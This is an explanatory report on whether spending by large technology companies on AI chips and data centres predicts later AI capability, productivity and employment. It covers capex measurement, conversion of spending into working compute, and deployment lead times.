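# Does spending on AI computing power forecast later AI capability, productivity and jobs?

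## Why spending on computing power might show what AI will do later

AI compute is the computing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A few very large technology companies pay for much of it through capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres, servers and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

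Companies spend most of this money before anyone can see its effects. Data centres take time to build, developers work on a model for months before they release it, and earlier technologies of comparable reach took years to show up in productivity statistics. Current spending might therefore help forecasters estimate how capable AI will be in two years, or how it will affect output and employment. How much it helps depends on the many factors that can change how spending affects capability, output and jobs.

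### From dollars to jobs

Companies first spend capex on chips, or on the buildings, power equipment and networking gear around them. Some capex has nothing to do with AI, and some of the rest adds computing capacity later than planned. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its expected spending for the year by $5 billion. Fitzgerald reports that it did so because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it.

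Chips add no usable computing power until someone installs, powers and connects them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI chips, counts them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million of these units by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running at that date if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The extra three months lowers the estimate of working compute by about 25%.

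Working compute trains and runs AI models, but often not the most capable ones. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Smaller developers and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements probably used some of the rest. So total spending can rise a lot without an equal rise in the compute used for the most capable models.

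People then have to use the models, and most of the companies that use them did not pay for the chips. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no clear relationship between how far a large American firm has adopted AI and how heavily it spends on capex, either within the technology sector or outside it. Many adopters rent AI through cloud platforms, so a retailer could reorganise its whole back office around AI and record no capex for it. Comparing each company's capex with its own later productivity will therefore miss most of any gains from the spending on chips.

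Finally, using AI may or may not change output and jobs. A programmer who uses AI to write code in half the time may still wait a week for a reviewer. Building data centres adds to GDP and employs electricians before any model has run in them, so those gains are not evidence that AI makes anyone more productive.

The total delay along this chain is the sum of the delays at each link, but the total effect is the product of the effects at each link. Suppose, for illustration, that a 10% increase at each stage produces an 8% increase at the next. After five links, a 10% increase in spending produces about 3% more output. If each link passes on 60% of the increase instead of 80%, the final figure is under 1%. Modest errors in estimating each link can therefore produce a large error in a jobs forecast, even when the spending figure is exact.

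### What the chips do once they are running

The same chip can do three quite different jobs, and each bears on a different later effect.

Training compute is the total calculation used to produce a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Other things equal, more training compute produces a more capable model, so it affects the next release. Experimental compute is used for research runs that look for better training methods, such as small-scale trials, tests of new ideas and models that are never released. The knowledge gained improves later models, but nobody can tell by how much from the number of chips. Inference compute runs finished models for users. It limits how many people can use AI and how much work they can hand over to it, so it is the kind of compute most closely tied to output and jobs.

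At three AI developers, most spending on research and development compute went to experiments and other work rather than to the final training runs for the models they released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the last two both Chinese developers. The sample is small and the estimates are very uncertain. Final runs probably made up a somewhat larger share of the calculation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

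Inference also uses a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after using more for research in 2024.

These proportions can shift without any change in total capital spending. A developer short of capacity for its customers can take chips away from researchers, which raises use this year but probably means somewhat less capability later. The parts can also move in opposite directions, so a forecaster who tracks only final training runs can mistake a shift toward research for an overall cut. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, took less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's development as a whole probably took more, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to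 about $9 billion in 2025.

### What a leading indicator has to do

A leading indicator is a data series that moves before another series and improves forecasts of it. Building permits are a familiar example. Builders in most of the United States need a permit before starting a house, and the Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December* lists permits among the ten components of its index of leading indicators for the U.S. economy.

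To count as a leading indicator, permits have to pass two tests. They have to move before housing starts do (a "start" is when someone breaks ground), and they have to improve a forecast that already uses past starts. The second test is much harder. Most economic series resemble their own recent past, so predicting that next month will look like this month works fairly well without any indicator. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, therefore ask whether a candidate has predictive content "above and beyond" what the target's own history contains.

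Building permits are a weaker example of a leading indicator than their reputation suggests. They lead housing starts only briefly, since *Housing Starts and Building Permits*, from the US National Association of Home Builders, reports that nearly half of single-family homes start in the month of the permit and more than 90% within two months. Teplin (1978), in *Uses and Abuses of Residential Building Permits in Forecasting Private Housing Starts*, found that between 1960 and 1976 the monthly peaks and troughs in permits usually came after those in starts. Some permitted homes are also never built. In 2022 starts of multifamily units were 20.6% below permits, according to the Census Bureau's *New Residential Construction Data Relationships between Permits, Starts, and Completions*. Abandoned projects, redesigns, reclassified buildings and a growing backlog contributed to the gap. The FRED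 Blog's *You can build a house on paper* shows that starts fall faster than permits in downturns, when forecasters most need the two to agree, as builders shelve projects they already have permission to build. Companies can also shelve data centres they have announced.

An indicator can be redundant in historical data and still be the best one available when a forecast is made. Econbrowser's *Follow up on Housing Permits and Housing Starts* (2007) gives an example. The economist Menzie Chinn used monthly data from 1987 to 2007 to test whether past changes in housing permits helped to explain changes in housing starts, and found overwhelming evidence that they did. A reader then suggested adding the inventory of houses. When Chinn reran the regression, recent changes in permits were no longer statistically significant, and he conceded that permits added essentially nothing once inventories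 were included. But the inventory figures came out later than the permit figures, so someone forecasting in real time might have to use permits anyway.

An indicator can pass the standard statistical test and still forecast unreliably. Stock and Watson examined up to 43 candidate indicators in each of seven rich countries over 1959–1999, and found that a significant result in that test was little or no guide to whether the indicator had forecast reliably.

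### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that AI spending predicts AI's effects may mean that spending causes them. Capable models take compute to train and run, so on this view more compute now leads to more capable models and more use of them later. Testing this requires cases where compute changes but other factors don't. Developers can create such cases by training the same design at several scales and measuring how performance changes. Outside the laboratory, researchers can look for accidental shortages, such as a late delivery that leaves one company short of chips for reasons unrelated to how promising AI looks. If that company's models or sales then fall behind, compute probably mattered.

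Others mean that spending shows what informed buyers expect. The companies placing the orders see unreleased models and customers' plans, so the amount they are willing to pay may reflect some of that private knowledge. Evidence for this would be that past spending plans forecast later demand better than the public information available at the time. But spending is a less clear sign of expectations when buyers have other motives. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026), a paper on whether AI is in a financial bubble, describes the capital spending of the hyperscalers (the few companies that own very large cloud data centres) as "partly defensive", since a company that stays out may lose customers to its rivals. That risk can justify a data centre even to a buyer who expects rather little from AI.

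The weakest claim is that spending and effects rise together. Two series that both grow steadily will correlate almost perfectly whether or not they are related, and nearly everything about AI has grown since 2023. Something else may drive both, or the effects may be driving the spending. If the correlation disappears once a third factor is added to the forecast, as it did for permits and inventories, that suggests the third factor drives both.

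Timing alone cannot distinguish between these claims. At a 1969 conference, the economist James Tobin made this point against colleagues who argued that money drives the economy because changes in the money supply come before changes in income. He had built two model economies, one in which money drove the business cycle and one in which it had no effect. The timing looked more like money causing income in the second model. Tobin argued that the real central bank had been supplying money on demand, as shoemakers supply shoes, and that nobody would try to control national income by fixing the output of shoes. Part of the demand for compute is likewise a response to demand for AI. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic sought more compute because demand for its models was growing rapidly.

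Suppose lenders become nervous about something unrelated to AI, and companies cut their chip orders by a third although nobody's opinion of the technology has changed. If computing power is an input to AI progress, capability and use should grow more slowly after a delay. If spending matters only as a sign of what buyers believe, the forecast should stay the same, because their beliefs haven't changed. If spending and AI progress merely rose together, the cut gives no reason to expect any particular outcome.

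All three claims can be partly true at once, as they are for housing permits. The Philadelphia Fed observes that a rise in permits may mean higher demand now or an expectation of higher demand later, and most builders must also get a permit before they build. A forecaster doesn't need to separate these explanations while conditions stay the same, but when conditions change, it helps to know which one accounted for the link.

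### Capability may come before the spending

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, complicates the case for using spending to forecast capability, because it places improvements in capability before investment. It sorts the public data on AI into three stages. In the first, capability improves and costs fall, as measured by the length of task that models can complete and the price of chips. In the second, firms invest in AI and adopt it, as measured by capital spending, data-centre construction and surveys of firms. In the third, productivity and the labour market change enough to show up in national statistics, and the measures are productivity in industries more and less exposed to AI and unemployment among the young. Soto, Thieu and Allen judged in July 2026 that the economy was in a buildout phase, with investment booming and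 adoption rising, but that effects on jobs had not spread widely.

The sequence comes from histories of earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning those that many industries adopt and build upon. Soto and colleagues use it to organise their indicators but do not test it on AI. If the sequence holds for AI, spending is a lagging indicator of capability, rising only after capability improves. Recent history gives this some support. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, users and revenue followed, and then Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. Epoch AI describes the same order of events.

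AI capability and spending on compute probably drive each other. A capable model attracts customers and investors, their money buys compute, and the compute helps to produce the next model. Spending therefore follows one generation of models and precedes the next, and will correlate with the capability of both. It improves a forecast of capability only if it adds information to the existing capability trend, which may already contain most of the same information. Productivity and jobs change later in the sequence, so spending is more likely to move before they do, but there are more steps in between, and each one weakens the relationship. Investment and adoption occur at the same stage, so this account doesn't establish which of them moves first.

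Soto and colleagues call one spending series, data-centre construction, a leading indicator. They write that it leads "anticipated computing demand" because builders put up the shell before anyone fills it with machines. Construction is good evidence that somebody expects to need computers, but much weaker evidence that customers will use them.

### The order of work

A forecaster does best to begin at the far end of the chain, with the target, and then go back to the money:

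1. Choose one outcome and one date, and write down a forecast from that outcome's own past. Spending has to improve on this number.
2. Estimate how much of the reported capex goes to AI hardware, then how much working compute it will become, and when.
3. Divide that compute among final training runs, experiments and inference.
4. From training and experiments, estimate what later models will be able to do. From inference, estimate how much work they could do for users, and check that against how much people actually use them.
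5. Go from use to output and jobs, keeping the effect of the construction boom in a separate account.
6. Try the same method on past years, with only the data that people had at the time. If it does no better than the forecast in step 1, keep that forecast.
7. Only then ask what the buyers seem to expect. Their spending is already in the forecast as compute, and counting it again as expert opinion needs a reason to think that they know something the earlier steps left out.

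## Measuring what is spent on AI hardware

No official statistic measures spending on AI hardware directly, so forecasters have to infer it from companies' reported capital spending, their guidance about future capital spending, sales of AI chips, official data on data-centre construction or investment in computers, or AI developers' compute bills. These measures cover different buyers and purchases. For 2025, one grew 69% and another roughly quadrupled.

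### Capex and guidance

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta publish their capital expenditure (capex) about a month after each quarter ends. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up annual capex for these four and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their capex therefore covers most of the buildout.

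The table gives the series in billions of dollars. The October column shows the guidance that Fitzgerald collected after the third-quarter results. He does not track Oracle.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, June forecast | 2026, October guidance | 2027, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
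| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 without Oracle | 1,090 |

Adding the June figure for Oracle to the October guidance gives $785–805 billion for 2026, about 5% more than Wachter and Wachter expected. The other four companies had already spent over $515 billion of this by the end of September, and their third-quarter capex was 84% higher than a year earlier.

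The figures in the 2027 column are much less certain. When Wachter and Wachter wrote, no company had issued formal guidance for 2027, so they estimated each figure from signed contracts, leases and capacity targets. In October the companies still gave only phrases such as "increase significantly" instead of figures. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies he considers will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, which is close to the $985 billion that Wachter and Wachter's estimates imply for the same four.

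Companies' guidance is available earlier than reported capex, since most give a figure for the year in January or February. Contracts cover spending further into the future. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which rents most of its compute, expects to spend more than $895 billion under its own commitments. About $448 billion of that falls before the end of 2030. These long-term totals are hard to turn into a forecast for any single year.

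### What capex includes and leaves out

Capex includes things that have nothing to do with AI. Amazon's capex was $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but only $51.1 billion of it was for AWS, its cloud business. Much of Amazon's other capex pays for warehouses and delivery.

Soto and colleagues suggest a rough way to isolate AI investment in official data on computers, which is to extend the trend from before 2023 and count everything above it as AI. The same method can be tried on capex. The five companies' combined capex was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023. Subtracting that amount from each later year leaves $76 billion in 2024 and $231 billion in 2025, so the AI part tripled in a year when total capex grew 69%. Including non-AI spending therefore distorts the growth rate of AI investment as well as its level. The tripling is approximate, because some of the original $150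 billion was already for AI and ordinary cloud spending might have grown anyway. Soto and colleagues warn that the method becomes less reliable the further the old trend is extended.

Capex also leaves out a lot of AI capacity, because companies rent some of what they use. Meta has agreed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and to lease them from 2028 and 2029. Other investors will pay the remaining $33 billion or so, which won't appear in Meta's capex during construction. Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. If leasing keeps growing, capex could slow while the buildout continues at the same pace.

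Some buyers are missing from the five-company series. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four "neoclouds" (smaller companies, such as CoreWeave, that specialise in renting out AI computing) spent $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. Google also makes chips to sell to other companies, and it records the cost of those chips as inventory instead of capex.

Accounting differences also make the totals less accurate. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so Microsoft's "2025" figure in the table covers July 2024 to June 2025. When spending is rising quickly, this makes the 2025 total too low. Companies also differ on finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft's figures include the leases, Meta's include the repayments on them, and the other three companies' figures exclude them. Oracle's capex also excludes arrangements in which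 customers prepay or bring their own chips. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports a July estimate from the data company FactSet of nearly $800 billion for 2026, which includes both finance leases and customer prepayments.

These differences can change the growth rate. *A pivotal shift* (Nusca, 2026) reports S&P Global's August estimates for the same five companies plus SpaceX, which now owns xAI. S&P estimates spending of $470 billion in 2025 and $870 billion in 2026, an increase of 85%, compared with 98% in Wachter and Wachter's June figures. S&P's 2025 total is also $89 billion higher. Adding xAI explains less than half of that gap, so differences in fiscal years and lease definitions probably explain much of the rest.

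Mixing definitions of capex can make spending seem to fall when it hasn't. Subtracting the $515 billion already spent from the October guidance leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026. Google and Meta need $112–132 billion of that to meet their own guidance. That would leave about $93 billion for Amazon and Microsoft combined, down from roughly $124 billion in the third quarter. A sudden cut is unlikely, because Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. The apparent drop arises at least partly because Amazon's guidance covers only cash capex, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon includes finance leases.

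### Counting the same chips twice

A single AI server can appear in three companies' accounts. Nvidia records the sale of the chips, Amazon records the purchase as capital expenditure, and Anthropic records the rent it pays Amazon. Adding chip sales, capital expenditure and labs' rent would count the same hardware three times.

The same problem affects long-term commitments. Anthropic has promised to buy capacity from Google, and Google has promised to buy the equipment it needs to serve its customers, so the $895 billion and the $924 billion probably overlap. Wachter and Wachter's estimate of Amazon's 2027 capex relies partly on capacity that Amazon has agreed to supply to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the estimate is not independent of those labs' plans.

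Neocloud capex can be added to hyperscaler capex without double counting. When a hyperscaler rents from a neocloud, it records the payment as an operating expense, so the hardware appears only in the neocloud's capex.

### Higher prices can look like more computing

A company that pays more for the same chips reports higher capex but gets no extra compute. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment. If their prices rose by 10%, Google would have to spend about 6.5% more to build the same capacity.

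Memory is now the most likely source of such increases. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, at 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024. Some of that rise comes from newer chips carrying more memory, which improves them. Soto and colleagues suggest using Korean export prices to track the price of memory itself, because Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory.

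Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. When rental prices rise, a lab's spending can grow faster than the amount of compute it gets.

### Chip sales

Chip sales are a closer measure of computing power than any of the capex figures, because they cover every buyer and exclude warehouses and office buildings. Epoch AI estimates sales of each type of chip from financial reports and company disclosures. It then converts the chips to H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations with that of an H100.

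Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents matters because chips keep getting more powerful. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of TPUs, the chips Broadcom makes with Google, rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that their combined computing power doubled over the same period, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI finds that, by this measure, the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The estimates are more precise for some chips than for others. For the first quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts the number of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips at about 550,000, with a likely range of 467,000 to 647,000. The range for Huawei's 910C chip is 6,250 to 25,000 and comes with a note not to take it "too literally". The estimates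 for Amazon's own chips have no range.

Quarterly sales figures can lag behind or run ahead of hardware deliveries. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips by October 2026, but it had recorded no revenue from them in its latest financial quarter, which ended in July. Conversely, a chipmaker may record a sale to a server manufacturer well before any cloud company receives the finished machine. Putting the chips into operation takes more time, which the next section covers.

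### Official statistics

The US Census Bureau publishes a monthly figure for private data-centre construction. This can show a change before the computers arrive, but it covers only the buildings, and most of the money goes on the equipment inside. At Google, data centres accounted for about 35% of infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026. Soto and colleagues suggest that if capex keeps rising while new construction levels off, builders may be running into supply constraints.

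The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's national accounts have a quarterly series for investment in "computers and peripheral equipment". It includes the servers that the construction figures leave out, but also ordinary office computers. Broader categories obscure the growth in AI spending even more. Nusca reports that inflation-adjusted US spending on information processing equipment grew 51% between early 2021 and the second quarter of 2026, to $752 billion. Capex at the five companies, which is not adjusted for inflation, is on course to be about five times as high in 2026 as in 2022.

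Both official series cover only the United States, while company capex is global. About 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so US data miss more than a quarter of the hardware. They are still the right data for questions about the US economy, and better than worldwide capex divided by US GDP.

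### The labs' own bills

Forecasting the capability of the most advanced models requires knowing what their developers spend on compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. At that rate, it would spend about $40 billion in a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Its spending is quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's is tripling.

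OpenAI is probably still the bigger spender over the full year. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of that to research and training and $2.7 billion to inference. Those two figures are based on press reports of Anthropic's accounts, and the inference figure is calculated from its reported profit margin, so they are less reliable than the 2026 figures in Anthropic's own filings.

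Anthropic's spending has probably grown faster than its compute in recent months. It spent about $6 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and $9.9 billion in the third. About half of the third-quarter total, $5 billion, was for short-term commitments that cost considerably more than the same compute would under a multi-year contract, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), which draws on the company's filing.

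A lab can also spend more without adding to the world's supply of computing power. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 was already running, so renting it moved about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI to Anthropic.

The labs' compute bills are also incomplete. Google and Meta own most of their chips and don't publish a separate compute bill for their AI labs. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, on chips that the labs' bills probably exclude. Epoch AI thinks counting those chips might raise each lab's compute by around 25%.

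Developers rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* often relies on power capacity and spending instead. An estimate of a lab's compute based on its spending can't show that spending predicts compute, because the reasoning would be circular.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

The five companies' combined capital expenditure grew 69% in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute about tripled that year and that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold. It based the OpenAI estimate mainly on the power capacity of the company's data centres rather than on spending data.

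Better chips explain part of the difference. AI chips have been getting about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 69% more money should buy about 2.2 times as much compute. Newly installed compute actually grew about 2.7-fold. The rest probably came from the five companies putting a larger share of their capex into AI, and from other buyers.

The total stock of computing power can grow even when capex is flat, because capex measures only what companies bought in one year, and most of the chips they bought earlier are still running. Epoch AI's figures imply that if the world had installed only as much compute in 2025 as it did in 2024, the stock would still have grown by nearly three quarters.

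OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in a year, from about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It grew faster than the world's total because OpenAI rented a rising share of the chips that other companies had bought. Someone forecasting OpenAI's next models from capital spending would have assumed that its computing power grew only 1.7-fold.

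Forecasters can't correct for this by multiplying capex growth by a constant, because the ratio between capex growth and compute growth changes. In 2026 capex growth rose to 85% or more, but growth in the compute sold shows no sign of having risen and may have slowed. Higher prices could explain the difference, and so could a lull between chip generations, as Epoch AI suggests.

### How well people have predicted capex

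Companies have recently spent more than they said they would. In early 2025, Alphabet told investors to expect about $75 billion of capital expenditure for the year, and Meta said $60–65 billion. Alphabet ended up spending $91 billion and Meta $72 billion.

Spending guidance has also risen during 2026. In January the guidance for Fitzgerald's four companies, including an estimate for Microsoft, totaled a little over $640 billion. The total rose to $720–745 billion by July and was $720–740 billion in October. If the companies finish in the middle of the October range, they will have spent about 14% more than the January total. Amazon, Google and Meta each raised their guidance by 10–12%, so no single company caused the underestimate.

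Outside forecasts were also too low, partly because they relied on the companies' guidance. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' spending at nearly $700 billion. In May, Epoch AI expected their capex to grow by about 70%, as it had in 2025. Wachter and Wachter's June forecast implied $690 billion for Fitzgerald's four companies, but the companies' own figures exceeded that within weeks.

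Adding 10–15% to each January's guidance would have predicted spending fairly well in both years. But both were part of the same boom, and nobody knows how accurate guidance will be when spending falls. Microsoft's October cut, which followed late deliveries, suggests that supply can limit spending even when companies want to buy more. S&P Global expects capex to keep rising in 2027, to more than $1.3 trillion for its six companies, and then to flatten in 2028. The 2028 forecast will be a harder test than the forecasts so far because it predicts a change of direction.

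### Which measure to use

| Question | Where to start |
|---|---|
| How much will the largest companies spend next year? | Guidance, adjusted for its recent errors, with signed leases and purchase commitments as a check |
| How much AI compute will the world have? | Chip sales in H100-equivalents |
| How much compute will the leading labs have for new models and users? | The labs' power capacity where they disclose it, otherwise their bills, corrected for changes in rental prices |
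| Is the US buildout about to slow? | Monthly Census construction data, read alongside capex guidance |
| How much does AI investment add to US output? | National-accounts data on computers and construction, after allowing for imports |
| What do the buyers expect from AI? | Guidance and long-term commitments, since these record decisions before the hardware arrives |

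## Turning dollars into working computing power, with dates

One line of arithmetic turns a spending figure into computing power:

*new compute = spending × share that goes to AI ÷ cost per unit of compute*

The new compute starts work some time after companies spend the money. It then adds to the chips already running, minus any old ones that their owners switch off:

*working compute = last year's working compute + new compute online since then − retired chips*

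The spending term, from the previous section, is about $785–805 billion in 2026 for the five largest hyperscalers. The other terms are less certain, especially the cost per unit.

### The share that goes to AI

About 75% of hyperscaler capex in 2026 goes to AI infrastructure, according to *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026), which takes the figure from another analyst. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that Microsoft assigned nearly all of its planned $80 billion for 2025 to AI and data centres, while Alphabet said only "the majority" and Amazon "the vast majority".

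Subtracting pre-boom spending from total capex gives an AI share of 61% in 2025 and about 80% in 2026. So 75% is reasonable for now, and the share should rise as long as total capex grows much faster than ordinary spending. Axios notes that some of the AI money goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity or to maintaining existing systems, so it buys no chips this year.

### What $100 billion buys

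Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, or $32 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, $100 billion of AI spending buys 2 million H100-equivalents and 3.1 gigawatts. If the $100 billion is total capex and only 75% of it is for AI, it buys 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 2.4 gigawatts.

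Other estimates of the cost per gigawatt vary widely. Wachter and Wachter use $12.5 billion, but mention an estimate as high as $40 billion from Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Computing power per gigawatt varies too. New Carlisle gets about 640,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, while Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI at the end of 2025 work out to about 920,000.

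| Cost per gigawatt | Gigawatts from $100bn | H100-equivalents, at New Carlisle's rate | H100-equivalents, at OpenAI's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.5bn | 8.0 | 5.1 million | 7.3 million |
| $32bn | 3.1 | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |
| $40bn | 2.5 | 1.6 million | 2.3 million |
| $50bn | 2.0 | 1.3 million | 1.8 million |

The highest figure is nearly six times the lowest, mostly because the $12.5 billion is the cost of having a gigawatt for a year, while the other three figures are the cost of building one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that a gigawatt costs "on the order of $10-15 billion a year", and $12.5 billion is the middle of that range.

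The yearly and upfront figures agree fairly well once the upfront costs are converted to yearly ones. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts only three years. Wachter and Wachter break Van Nieuwerburgh's upfront estimate into about $28 billion for IT equipment, $11 billion for the facility and $2 billion for the grid connection. Epoch AI counts 24% of server costs and 13% of facility costs toward each year. Applying those rates to Van Nieuwerburgh's figures gives $8.4 billion a year, plus roughly $0.6 billion for electricity.

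So the first row of the table doesn't belong in a calculation that starts from capex, and without it the range is 1.3–2.9 million H100-equivalents. The correction also changes Wachter and Wachter's own scenarios. In the most modest one, companies end up with $1.76 trillion of AI capital, which they convert to 141 gigawatts. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that capital would buy only 44 gigawatts.

### Checking the price against 2025

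The New Carlisle price is too high for 2025 as a whole. The five hyperscalers owned about 71% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year. The world total had tripled during the year, so they must have added around 9.5 million. Their AI capex was $231 billion by the subtraction method, or $286 billion at a flat 75%. That implies $24,000–30,000 per H100-equivalent, about half the New Carlisle price.

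Part of the gap reflects real differences in chips and prices. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less computing per gigawatt than OpenAI's mostly newer Nvidia chips. Google pays its suppliers for its TPUs and so avoids Nvidia's prices. But part of the gap comes from the accounts. Companies lease some of their buildings and Microsoft's 2025 figure stops in June, which both make spending look too low and compute too cheap.

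Anyone starting from reported capex should probably still use the previous year's ratio, because most of the same accounting gaps will recur. At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, $100 billion of AI capex buys 3.3 million H100-equivalents.

If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the price per H100-equivalent falls from $30,000 in 2025 to about $23,000 in 2026. At that price, the five companies' roughly $600 billion of AI capex would add about 26 million H100-equivalents in 2026. An estimate based on chip sales is similar. If worldwide additions grow 2.5-fold from about 13 million and these companies keep their 71% share, they would add about 24 million. The 26 million estimate would be lower if higher memory prices have offset some of the usual improvement in cost-effectiveness.

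The conversion from power to computing capacity needs updating even more often. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity per watt grows by about 43% a year. OpenAI's estimated compute per gigawatt also rose by about 43% in 2025. A forecast that applies the 2025 figure for compute per gigawatt to gigawatts announced for 2028 will therefore be much too low.

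### When the compute arrives

Lead time is the delay between deciding to invest in computing power and being able to use it. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI (2025) estimated this delay for larger and larger investments by a single lab. As the lab grows, it runs out of quick ways to get more chips.

| What has to happen | Size of the lab's compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | close to zero |
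| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho's rule of thumb is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. The rule is loose, since later in the same article they treat eight months as the standard figure and call four months plausible. Single projects can also be much faster than the table suggests. xAI finished Colossus 1, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Epoch AI now finds that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, so the two to three years in the fourth row may be a little long for the data centre itself.

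These lead times start when a company makes its plan, but most capex appears in the accounts later, so adding two years to a reported capex figure would count much of the wait twice. Companies pay for land, buildings and power early and for chips late. Chips and other equipment take about two-thirds of the money, and that spending can become working compute within months. Buildings paid for this year will often house chips bought next year, so a forecaster who can separate the two kinds of spending should use a different delay for each.

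Delivered chips still need to be installed. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave said in May 2025 that this took about three months, and by late 2025 it took weeks. The wait can look longer in sales data, which may count chips still with a server manufacturer. The estimate for the end of 2025 is therefore wide, with 12–16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold probably running.

The faster the total number of chips sold grows, the larger the share that such a lag leaves not yet running. The number running is roughly the number sold divided by the yearly growth factor raised to the power of the lag in years. If the total triples each year, a six-month lag means dividing by the square root of 3, so about 42% of the chips sold are not yet running. If the total doubles each year, the share is about 29%.

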